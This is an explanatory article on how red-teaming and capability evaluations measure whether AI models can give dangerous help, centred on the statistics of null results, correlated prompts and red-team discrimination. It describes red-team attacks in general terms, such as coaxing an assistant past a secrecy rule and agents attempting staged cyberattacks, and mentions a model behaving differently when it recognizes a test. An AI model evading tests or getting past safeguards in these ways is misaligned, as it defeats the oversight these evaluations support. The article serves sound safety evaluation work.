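# Red-teaming and capability evaluations as evidence of whether AI systems can produce dangerous outputs

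## What is tested, and what a result is evidence for

Red-teaming and capability evaluations are the two main ways of testing whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can produce dangerous outputs, such as usable instructions for a biological weapon or code that breaks into a hospital's network. Red-teaming is an attempt to make an AI system produce outputs it should not. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best. AI companies run both before they release a model, and governments and outside researchers run them too. All of them cite the results when arguing about how dangerous a model is and who should have access to it.

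Red-teaming and capability evaluations both judge a model only by what it writes or does, without examining its internal workings. *STAR* (2024), which proposes a red-teaming method, makes the same distinction between testing behavior and looking "under the hood", though it notes that some red teams do get access to a model's internals. Judging by outputs is reasonable because outputs cause the harm, but the verdict then depends on which outputs the tester saw, which is partly a matter of chance.

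### From prompt to output

Most of these tests concern large language models, which are programs that continue text. The model receives the user's text, called the prompt, as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Suppose that, for some request, the model assigns a probability of 98 percent to "Sorry" as the first word of its reply and 2 percent to "Sure". About one reply in fifty will then begin with "Sure". Because each token depends on the ones before it, that reply may contain things the other forty-nine do not, and a tester who sends the request only once will probably miss them.

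A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, yet the same prompt often gets different replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to server traffic. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and as the batch size changes, so does the order in which the chips add up long lists of rounded numbers. This changes the sums very slightly, which is occasionally enough to change which token is chosen.

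In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, twenty times each under varying settings. For 18 to 28 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Even at temperature zero, 5 to 12 percent of prompts changed verdict. These figures probably don't carry over to weapons questions on the largest models. In the model Larsen examined most closely, the least stable prompts by far were requests for copyrighted text, where it is unclear what a model should do.

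A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, decides whether an output counts as dangerous. Larsen used other language models as judges. When Larsen swapped one judge for another on the same replies from a single model, the share of prompts with an unstable verdict fell from 32 to 27 percent.

### What a refusal can mean

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the refusals of 16 models across 14 categories of harm and found them mostly explicit and heavy on moral judgment, often with an offer of safer help. Refusals are the most visible of a system's safeguards, which are all the measures that stop a capable model from giving dangerous help. Besides training models to refuse, developers filter inputs and outputs and monitor accounts for signs of misuse.

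A refusal does not always come from a safeguard. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) separates refusals of tasks the model is unable to do from refusals of tasks it should not do. The two are hard to tell apart by their wording, because "I can't help with that" can mean either.

Suppose a bakery puts an AI assistant on its website, and a tester wants to find out whether it will reveal the bakery's honey cake recipe. The tester types "Can you give me the honey cake from the Saturday menu?" and the assistant replies "I'm sorry, I can't do that." This reply has several possible explanations. The recipe may not be in the model's training data or instructions, so there is nothing to reveal. The recipe may be in the instructions with a rule to keep it secret, and the safeguard worked. Or the model may have read the message as an order for a cake, which a chatbot can't fill, rather than as a request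 for the recipe.

Further tests can distinguish these explanations. Asking plainly for the recipe clears up any misunderstanding of the request, and deleting the secrecy rule shows whether it was stopping the assistant from revealing the recipe. Someone from the bakery then has to check any recipe the assistant gives, since a model without the real one can still write a plausible version. These tests are worth the effort because a persistent customer might talk the assistant out of its secrecy rule, but couldn't get a recipe the assistant doesn't have.

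Researchers with access to a model's internals can also examine them directly. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the internal states behind the two kinds of refusal and found a common commitment to decline, which then takes a different form depending on the reason. Testers who can see only the model's replies have to rely on experiments like the ones at the bakery.

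### Three questions that reports run together

For weapons and cyberattacks, whether a model is dangerous is really three questions, and a test that answers one may provide almost no evidence about the others.

Capability evaluations test whether a model can give dangerous help at all. Testers set the model hard questions or tasks from the relevant field and try to draw out its full ability with better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. This is called elicitation, and a weak effort makes a model look less able than it is. Safeguards can also hide ability, because a refusal gets the same score as not knowing the answer, so evaluators often prefer to test a version that no longer refuses.

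Red-teaming tests whether a model will give dangerous help to someone who tries to get past its safeguards. Testers can't answer that question until they specify a threat model, which states who might misuse the system, for what purpose, and with what skill and resources. A model that withstands a fixed list of blunt requests, which represents a person who simply asks, may well fail against specialists who probe it for weeks as a determined attacker would. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six real exercises and found that most used a broad threat model, such as "find harmful behavior". Given little time, some testers kept returning to whatever was easiest to break. The paper recommends that testers establish, among other things, whether the red team's resources resemble the adversary's.

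Whether a model's help would make a real attack more likely to succeed depends on uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with the model over what that person can do with other resources, usually the internet. Trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't come closest to measuring uplift. Records of how people use released models also provide evidence about it. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the uplift a hacker gets from a language model depends on the hacker's existing expertise, on how the hacker uses the model and on the network under attack. Red-teaming the model by itself may provide some evidence about the first two but cannot address the third.

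Whether a model will answer a dangerous question, whether its answer is correct, and whether that answer adds to what is already available are separate questions. A model that answers every question about pathogens but gets the answers wrong has failed a red-team test, yet it would be of little use to a terrorist. A very capable model may have safeguards that, for now, prevent it from giving dangerous answers. A correct answer adds little if the same information is in any university library. Yet CSET found at a workshop with government, academic and industry participants that testers often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. CSET suggests testing safeguards by running an unguarded version of the model alongside the guarded one, which would at least show how much the safeguards contribute.

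### Positive and null results

If a tester gets a dangerous output and gets it again by repeating the procedure, the model can produce that output, no matter how often it refuses in other tests. A null result, in which no dangerous output appears, is much weaker evidence. It shows that this procedure, with these prompts and this many attempts, did not find one. Different wording or another thousand attempts might have. CSET similarly states that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

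Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses probability to explain why a finding is stronger evidence than a null result. Kaur compares the hypothesis that some way of asking will get the output from the model with the hypothesis that no way of asking will. If a procedure raises a false alarm one time in a hundred, a reproduced finding favors the first hypothesis by a factor of a hundred. A null result for a rare output is almost equally probable under both hypotheses, so it gives an undecided reader little reason to favor either, however many prompts the test contained.

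The strength of a red-teaming result as evidence depends on whether it can be reproduced and on the false-alarm rate. A judge without the right training can mistake confident nonsense for a working method. Even a genuine finding shows only that the output is possible, not how often it would occur in ordinary use or whether it would help anyone carry out an attack.

A null result can be strong evidence that something is absent if the search would probably have found it. Seeing no bus in a quick look around a small car park is excellent evidence that there is no bus there, but the same look is very weak evidence that there is no earring. Kaur makes this point against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. If the question is whether a model gives harmful replies to one prompt in 100 or one in 200, then on Kaur's figures a run of 520 prompts with no harmful replies is about fourteen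 times as probable at the lower rate, which is strong evidence by most standards. For harms a thousand times rarer, the same result is almost no evidence.

These two positions are compatible, because one concerns whether a model can ever produce an output and the other concerns how often it does. It is a mistake to treat a null result about frequency as proof that the model cannot produce the output, or to report a frequency as though it depended only on the model. As Kaur notes, the observed rate also depends on the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how the testers drew their samples, and changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

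A null result, in which a red team fails to break a model, can be stronger evidence when the testers are skilled. The failure is informative if the team regularly breaks models that are dangerous in the relevant way and rarely breaks acceptable ones. If the team breaks almost every model, dangerous or acceptable, a rare failure is not evidence of which kind of model it was testing. Anyone who cites a null result therefore needs to show what the test would have caught.

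### From war games to weapons tests

Feffer and colleagues trace the idea of red-teaming back hundreds of years, and the term "red team" to the 1960s, when the US military used it for the side that played the Soviet Union against a blue team. Computer security specialists adopted the term for people who imitate an attacker's methods against a particular network. Success there is usually easy to see, because the red team either gets in or doesn't. Red-teaming a language model has no equally clear criterion for success, and the first large studies ran into this problem immediately.

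In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind had one model write half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7 percent) as offensive. When they trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, the rate for the same chatbot rose above 40 percent, but 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible" (for example, what would you do if you were invisible?). They were careful to describe a test that finds no failures as evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases".

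For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get bad behavior out of a set of chatbots. The workers saw two replies at every turn, partly because "generative models are stochastic" and a second reply gives another chance to catch something. Other raters then reviewed a sample of the conversations and agreed poorly about which attacks had succeeded, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code. Some workers did ask for bomb-making instructions, but Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether those workers knew enough to judge the answers. That uncertainty is most of the problem in testing for weapons information, though it hardly matters for insults, and it is one reason why later tests relied on specialists.

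In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed that this was broader than the usual meaning in security and did not require adversarial attacks, and Feffer and colleagues called it strikingly vague. The order's reporting rules were more specific. Until official testing guidance existed, developers of the most powerful models were to report any red-team results on whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop or acquire, and on its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The order also counted a model as "dual-use" for its dangerous abilities even if safeguards kept users from accessing them, which separates capability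 from safeguards more clearly than its definition of red-teaming does.

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists that order under the same title and marks it as defunct. A new order followed in 2026. According to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*, it provides for voluntary government testing of models within 30 days of public release, compared with 90 in an earlier draft. Kaur reports that, as of 2026, every major laboratory publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model, typically by scoring the model's replies to a set of adversarial prompts, comparing the scores with those of earlier versions or with fixed thresholds, and reporting the outcome in a "system card" that accompanies the release. Regulators have begun to treat these results as their main empirical basis for oversight.

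## How much a null result can prove

Developers often report that a model gave no harmful replies to a fixed number of prompts. This result can rule out a high harm rate (the share of trials that yield a dangerous output) but not a low one. A short calculation shows roughly the lowest rate it can rule out.

### The chance of a clean run

Suppose one in ten of a factory's matches is a dud. The chance that three matches from different boxes all light is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, so someone who strikes three matches and finds no duds has learned very little about the factory. The same calculation applies to prompts. If a model gives a dangerous reply with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent (knowing the result of one wouldn't help predict another), the chance of seeing no dangerous replies in n trials is (1 − p)^n.

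Testers know the number of trials, n, but not the rate of harmful outputs, p, so they solve for the rate at which a clean run, with no harmful outputs, would happen only 5 percent of the time: (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if an event doesn't occur in n trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. This confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that this particular model is below the bound may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what the tester knew about the model beforehand.

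Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who claimed zero deaths from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can claim only that the death rate is probably below 3 percent.

Kaur applies the same reasoning to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests that many developers and researchers use. If a model gives no harmful replies to any of the 520, its harm rate is below 0.57 percent, or one in 174, with 95 percent confidence. But many lower rates are still worrying. A model with a true harm rate of one in 1,000 has a 59 percent chance (0.999^520) of giving no harmful replies on the test. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification, because a tester who treats that result as a pass will pass this model more often than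 not. For a harm rate of one in 10,000, the probability is 95 percent.

A test that finds no harmful replies also can't show that the harm rate is above zero, however high the true rate may be. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard exact method gives a lower bound of zero whenever the sample contains no harmful replies, and that for rare harms a tester may need an extremely large sample to get a lower bound above zero. The test therefore gives a range from zero to the upper bound, but doesn't show where in that range the model's harm rate lies.

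All of this assumes the judge would have recognized a dangerous reply. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any trial that reports zero side effects how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. If a judge notices only half of the harmful replies, finding none in 520 replies puts the true harm rate below about 1.15 percent rather than 0.57 percent.

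### How far a clean run should change someone's mind

A regulator who reads about a clean run already has some opinion of the model and wants to know how much to revise it. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model has an elevated harm rate and that it has an acceptable rate half as high. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate. For a clean run of n trials, it is (1 − elevated rate)^n divided by (1 − acceptable rate)^n.

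Kaur compares an elevated rate of 1 percent with an acceptable rate of 0.5 percent. A clean run of 520 prompts has a probability of 0.54 percent at the elevated rate and 7.4 percent at the acceptable one, so the likelihood ratio is about 1/14, the factor of fourteen given earlier. The regulator multiplies the odds that the model has the elevated rate by this ratio. A regulator who started at even odds would end up at 14 to 1 against, or about a 7 percent chance. If both rates were ten times lower, the same clean run would have a probability of 59 percent at the elevated rate and 77 percent at the acceptable one. The ratio would then be 0.77, and the regulator would move only from 50 percent to 44 percent.

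In the first example, even the acceptable model produces a clean run only 7.4 percent of the time, because at a rate of 0.5 percent it gives an average of two or three harmful replies in a run of 520. A clean run is therefore strong evidence, but a tester will rarely get one. A developer who required a clean run before release would reject 93 percent of the models that this comparison counts as acceptable.

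This affects how to read one of Kaur's main findings, that above a certain harm rate a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. Kaur measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles or halves the odds. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong when the elevated rate is 0.13 percent. At 1 percent, the clean run provides 3.8 bits and the single failure 2.8.

At 1 percent, however, both results favor the acceptable model. A model with a 1 percent harm rate should give about five harmful replies in 520, so a tester who sees only one has reason to think the rate is lower. By the same calculation, two or three harmful replies also favor the lower rate, and only four or more favor 1 percent. Kaur acknowledges this reversal and puts it at twice the crossing rate, or about 0.27 percent, but the paper's introduction gives the 1 percent comparison without mentioning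 the reversal.

The finding can be taken at face value only for elevated rates between 0.13 and 0.27 percent. At 0.2 percent, for example, a clean run provides 0.75 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, while a single failure provides 0.25 bits of evidence that it is dangerous. Below 0.13 percent, a failure is stronger evidence than a clean run. As the rate falls further, the evidence from a failure approaches one bit and the evidence from a clean run approaches zero. One reproduced failure is enough to show that a model can produce an output at all, so none of this applies to that question.

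### How many prompts a claim requires

Testers can also use the formula before a test to calculate how many prompts they need. To shift the odds by a given factor, they need roughly the natural logarithm of that factor divided by the difference between the elevated and acceptable rates. The table below shows Kaur's results for four elevated rates. In the rows about odds, the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

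| What a clean run would achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds toward "acceptable" by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5 percent | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

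A harm that is ten times rarer requires a test ten times larger. AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for the first three rows at a rate of one in 100, but for none of them at one in 1,000. The largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

Kaur's paper is a July 2026 preprint by a single author at APIsec, a security company, so readers can't rely on peer review. They can check the arithmetic with a calculator, though, and the table's entries are correct. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the underlying bound dates from 1983. The paper's contribution is to apply that bound to AI testing.

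Kaur sets the "acceptable" rate at half the elevated rate because safety reports most often claim a 50 percent reduction. When the elevated rate is 1 percent, shifting the odds by a factor of 100 then takes 915 prompts, as the table shows. Setting the acceptable rate at zero would only reduce that number to 459, while setting it at 0.9 percent would raise it to about 4,600.

Kaur's claims about which existing benchmarks are big enough are shakier, because they depend on assumed harm rates. They include estimates of statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference. If one model has a harm rate of 1 percent and another has a rate of 0.5 percent, AdvBench has only a 22.6 percent chance of detecting the difference, and a tester would need about 3,679 prompts per model to raise that chance to 80 percent. But if the rates are 8 and 4 percent, four of the eight benchmarks are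 large enough. Kaur takes the 8 percent from the study by Ganguli and colleagues, which tested the chatbots of 2022, and describes such reference rates as "defensible rather than authoritative". Two of the eight benchmarks don't try to elicit harmful replies. XSTest uses safe prompts to measure how often a model refuses needlessly, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz.

The claim that some harms are too rare for any feasible benchmark has a similar weakness. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the feasible limit, and a clean run of that length can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Yet Perez and colleagues had a model write half a million test questions in 2022. Many of the questions were so similar that they were worth far fewer than that many independent trials, which suggests that the limit is on the variety of prompts and on judging the replies,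 rather than on the number of prompts. Kaur does not claim that harmful outputs about biological or chemical weapons in particular are too rare to test for, because nobody has good estimates of those rates.

Testers may also be able to get around this limit. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes importance sampling, in which the tester draws replies from a second model that produces harmful ones more often, then corrects for how much less probable each reply is under the tested model. This gives an estimate of a rare harm from far fewer samples, so a harm too rare for a benchmark to detect may still be measurable. It doesn't contradict Kaur's result, which covers only tests that count failures in independent trials of the model itself.

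### How the cost of a mistake sets the standard

The row of the table a regulator should demand depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay an acceptable one. If it is 100 times as bad, the regulator should approve the release only if the odds that the model is dangerous are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, a clean run must shift the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of one in 100 and 92,097 at one in 10,000. If the regulator already thinks the odds are 1 to 10, the run must shift them only by a factor of ten, which takes 458 and 46,049 prompts respectively.

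Raising the standard of evidence requires far fewer extra prompts than testing for rarer harms. If a wrong release were 10,000 times as bad as a needless delay, rather than 100 times, the number of prompts would only double, from 915 to about 1,830, because a second independent clean run of 915 shifts the odds by another factor of 100. If the harm were 100 times rarer, the number of prompts would rise about a hundredfold. Catastrophic harms are therefore hard to rule out mainly because they may be rare in testing, and much less because of their severity.

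Using the upper bound as the model's harm rate, instead of comparing hypotheses, can mislead. A planner who multiplied 0.57 percent by a million similar requests would prepare for 5,700 harmful replies. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that haven't happened yet, warns that using upper bounds this way "in an effort to be conservative" can backfire. If one model has passed 500 prompts and another has passed 50,000, the bound makes the first look a hundred times as dangerous, when the only known difference is that the second had a longer test. Drug regulators face the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three can assign too high a frequency to a side effect that no trial participant had. The statistics paper recommends stating prior information openly and keeping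 the whole range of possible rates in the calculation.

### Why a skilled team can learn more from one attempt

Unlike a tester with a fixed list of prompts, a red team can study the model's replies and adapt. A single failed campaign by a good team can provide as much evidence as thousands of clean replies to fixed prompts. Suppose a team gets harmful output from 90 of 100 dangerous models and 10 of 100 acceptable ones. It fails on 10 dangerous models and 90 acceptable ones, so a failure on a new model favors "acceptable" by 9 to 1, or 3.17 bits. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean replies to fixed prompts with a harm rate of one in 1,000 to provide as much evidence.

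The number of dangerous models a team breaks isn't enough to determine how strongly its failure to break a model suggests that the model is acceptable. A second team might also break 90 of the 100 dangerous models but break 85 of the 100 acceptable ones. It fails on 10 dangerous models and 15 acceptable ones, so its failure favors "acceptable" by only 1.5 to 1, or 0.58 bits. Kaur calls the difference between these teams discrimination. Both teams would have the same attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the unwanted output, on dangerous models, so that rate wouldn't show the difference.

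The caption to Kaur's table of these examples says that one campaign by the discriminating team and five by the other differ by "two orders of magnitude" in evidence. This is an exaggeration, because the table gives them nearly equal values of 3.17 and 2.92 bits. Five campaigns by each team would provide 15.85 and 2.92 bits, a ratio of about five. The conclusion that discrimination matters still holds, but the 90, 85 and 10 percent figures are Kaur's illustrations and don't describe any real red team.

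To find its own figures, a team needs a positive control, a model it already knows has the dangerous capability. The team attacks this model in the same way as the new one and records how often the attacks succeed. The conditions have to match because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a red team's results can depend heavily on its members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and whether the model has access to tools. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the dangerous capability in them.

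A few successes against a positive control are weak evidence that a team is reliable. If a team breaks the control in three campaigns out of three, its success rate is probably above 37 percent, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 5 percent. But that means it might still miss a dangerous model 63 percent of the time, so it can't claim 9 to 1 odds from one failed campaign. Even if it breaks only 10 percent of acceptable models, its failure could favor "acceptable" by only about 1.4 to 1. Showing a 90 percent success rate with 95 percent confidence requires 29 successes in a row, which would take a lot of expert time.

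The control also has to resemble the model under test. A control that is easier to break makes the team look more capable than it is, and so does a tested model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. The success rate against acceptable models is even harder to estimate, because it requires models known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit when the exact rate is unknown. If a team breaks 90 percent of dangerous models and at most half of acceptable ones, it is at least five times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against a dangerous one.

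Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it involves a hundred prompts. An expert chooses each prompt based on the previous reply, and if the expert starts with a mistaken idea of how the safeguards work, all hundred may fail for the same reason. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no information from the first. Even then, the trials may not be independent. Suppose the first team misses 10 percent of dangerous models because those models resist every technique its members know. Five members attacking one of those models separately will all fail, so the evidence from five failed campaigns will be about 9 to 1, whereas multiplying the results as though they were independent would give 59,049 to 1.

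### Prompts that resemble each other

Results on fixed prompts can also be correlated. Many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts, such as the same request in ten wordings, and a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the rest. Ten refusals from one family therefore provide little more evidence than a single refusal.

In the extreme case, AdvBench's 520 prompts would consist of 52 families of ten, with the same result for every prompt in a family. The test would then contain only 52 independent trials. A model with a 1 percent harm rate would have a 59 percent chance of producing no harmful outputs, compared with 0.5 percent if all 520 prompts were independent.

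Real families are less uniform, and statisticians correct for them with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. The average number of prompts in a family is m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would provide about as much information. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts have an effective sample size of about 153. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and that an exact confidence interval requires modeling the correlation itself.

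The correlation may be higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258, which made its 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule, the correlation was about 0.9, and the full question set was equivalent to roughly 130 independent questions. Neither paper tested harmful requests, but both show that the correction can be large.

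In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) used a language model to measure how similar in meaning the adversarial prompts in each benchmark were. They found clusters in every benchmark, including HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They then ran four sets of attacks on two small models and concluded that treating every prompt as independent can overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If AdvBench were as clustered as the worst case, its 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 93 independent ones, and a run with no harmful outputs would put the harm rate below roughly 3 percent rather than below 0.57 percent.

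Getting several replies to each prompt also creates families, and Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model shows how this can confuse the result. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported that Anthropic tried 328 harmful prompts and that Claude 2 gave a harmful response in four cases. According to Kaur, a response counted as harmful if the judge rated it worse than a standard refusal. If the prompts are treated as independent trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of harmful responses is 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

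But the four cases are prompts, and Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual replies, and the report doesn't give the number that were harmful. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its replies was harmful, then between 4 and 20 replies were harmful, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent. According to the report, one of the four prompts got past the model's safeguards in about half of its replies. Since nearly all the other prompts produced no harmful replies, this is a sign that replies to the same prompt are strongly correlated.

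Whether the developer counts replies or prompts would matter even more for a null result. Zero harmful replies in 1,640 independent trials would put the harm rate below 0.18 percent, while zero in 328 would put it below 0.91 percent. The right figure for five replies to each of 328 prompts lies between the two, and readers can't calculate it unless the developer reports the correlation between replies to the same prompt. Kaur's proposed reporting template includes this correlation and the number of replies per prompt.

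Asking a judge model to rate the same reply repeatedly has the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times and found that, on its main test set, the ten ratings gave only as much information as one to two independent ratings. If the correlation between ratings is ρ, the effective number of ratings can't exceed 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, a thousand ratings count as at most two. If a judge model overlooks a dangerous reply because it doesn't understand the chemistry, asking it again probably won't help.

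### Tasks with several steps

To carry out a cyberattack, an AI agent (a model that can take actions with software tools) may have to complete several steps in order. Agents rarely complete them all, so testers often set up the situation at the start of each step and let the agent try from there. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what it means if the agent fails every time.

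In their example, the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each one. If the agent's chance of success at every step were 8.8 percent, it would still fail all forty attempts 2.5 percent of the time, because 0.912^40 is about 0.025. So the tester can't rule out, with 97.5 percent confidence, a success rate that high. The implications for a real attack depend on what happens after a failure.

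Suppose every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, perhaps because the target detects the intrusion and locks it out. The agent then needs four successes in a row, and at 8.8 percent each, the chance of that is about 6 in 100,000. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that the agent could attempt individual steps 169 times before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent. If the agent instead keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and by the same test results it could make just 10 attempts before its chance might exceed 1 percent.

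Both figures rest on the assumption that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in a real attack than in the prepared test, whatever happened in earlier steps. The assumption fails if success depends on a hidden condition that affects every step. For example, suppose an agent can get through a company's network only when an administrator has left a password exposed, which is true at one company in ten. Tests at many companies will then show a 10 percent success rate at each step. Multiplying the rates for two steps gives 1 percent, but the agent will complete both at 10 percent of companies, because wherever the first step works, the second does too.

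## Which prompts are tested: breadth and representativeness

A test that produces no harmful outputs puts an upper limit on the harm rate only for the kinds of prompt it included. If an inspector throws 600 of a ferry company's adult life jackets into the water and they all float, the inspector would need to know something more, such as that the same factory made the children's jackets, to conclude that those float too. Similarly, applying a test result to real use assumes that the model will respond to real requests as it did to the tested ones.

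Kaur calls this a linking assumption and uses an extreme example to show why a test proves nothing about real use without one. Suppose a model gives harmful replies only to certain requests, which are very rare in the test but make up almost all of real use. The test will probably find no harmful replies, even though nearly every real user gets one.

### Spreading prompts over types of request

Suppose 90 percent of the requests a model receives are everyday questions and 10 percent are about pathogens. A tester draws 600 prompts from the everyday questions and gets no harmful replies. By the rule of three, the harm rate for everyday questions is below 0.5 percent. The tester has no results for pathogen requests, so their harm rate could be as high as 100 percent. The upper bound on the harm rate across all requests is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 percent + 0.1 × 100 percent, or 10.45 percent. Nearly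 all of this comes from the untested pathogen requests, so even six million harmless replies to everyday questions would only lower the bound to about 10 percent.

Spreading the same 600 prompts over both types helps a lot. The table below gives the 95 percent confidence bounds after a clean run. The last column shows the highest harm rate across all use at which a clean run would still happen 5 percent of the time.

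| Everyday prompts | Pathogen prompts | Bound for everyday questions | Bound for pathogens | Bound for all use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0.5% | 100% | 10.45% |
| 540 | 60 | 0.56% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 300 | 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 500 | 3% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The second row matches the real mix and gives the lowest bound for all use. But with only 60 pathogen prompts, the tester can't rule out harmful replies to almost one in twenty pathogen requests. If those are the replies that could get people killed, the third row is a better test, even though its bound for all use is higher.

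Oversampling matters more as the dangerous type of request gets rarer. If only one request in 1,000 were about pathogens, 600 prompts drawn at random from real use would have a 55 percent chance of including none. Even if the model gave a harmful reply to every pathogen request, this would add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall harm rate, so a developer who looked only at the average could easily miss the problem.

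A tester who oversamples dangerous requests has to correct for this when estimating the overall rate of harmful replies. Suppose 90 percent of real prompts are everyday ones and 10 percent are about pathogens, but the test has 300 of each. The model gives harmful replies to 3 everyday prompts (1 percent) and 30 pathogen prompts (10 percent). Dividing 33 by 600 gives 5.5 percent, which is far too high because half the test was about pathogens. Weighting each type by its share of real use gives 0.9 × 1 percent + 0.1 × 10 percent, or 1.9 percent. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling, which also corrects for oversampling, but it oversamples harmful replies rather than dangerous requests.

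The correction is accurate only if the assumed share of each type of request is accurate. If pathogens actually made up 20 percent of requests, the overall rate would be 2.8 percent. The calculation also leaves out any type of request that nobody thought of.

### Breadth and representativeness

Breadth is the number of kinds of request a test covers, and representativeness is how well its mix matches what real users or attackers send. A test with one prompt on each of 500 topics is broad but unrepresentative, because people ask about some topics much more often than others. Ten thousand messages drawn at random from a chatbot's logs are representative of what its users send but may include no questions about pathogens.

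A claim about an average, such as "fewer than one reply in 10,000 is harmful", requires a representative sample of prompts, or a broad one with known weights. A single failure refutes a worst-case claim, such as "nobody can get this information from the model", so the mix of prompts doesn't matter. Random sampling is a slow way to find that failure, so testers have to search for it, following up on any reply that looks promising. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarks partly by this back-and-forth between experts and the model, and by red-teaming's use in exploring new risks.

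To estimate how often real attackers would succeed, testers have to search for prompts as an attacker would. They also need some idea of what attackers want, which is why *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes a distribution over attack goals part of the threat model.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares forecasts from a representative sample of prompts with forecasts from a deliberately difficult one. For the representative sample, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. The difficult sample, "Challenging Prompts", consisted of real prompts selected because earlier models had handled them badly. When the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed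 by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the representative sample predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, about as often as guessing would.

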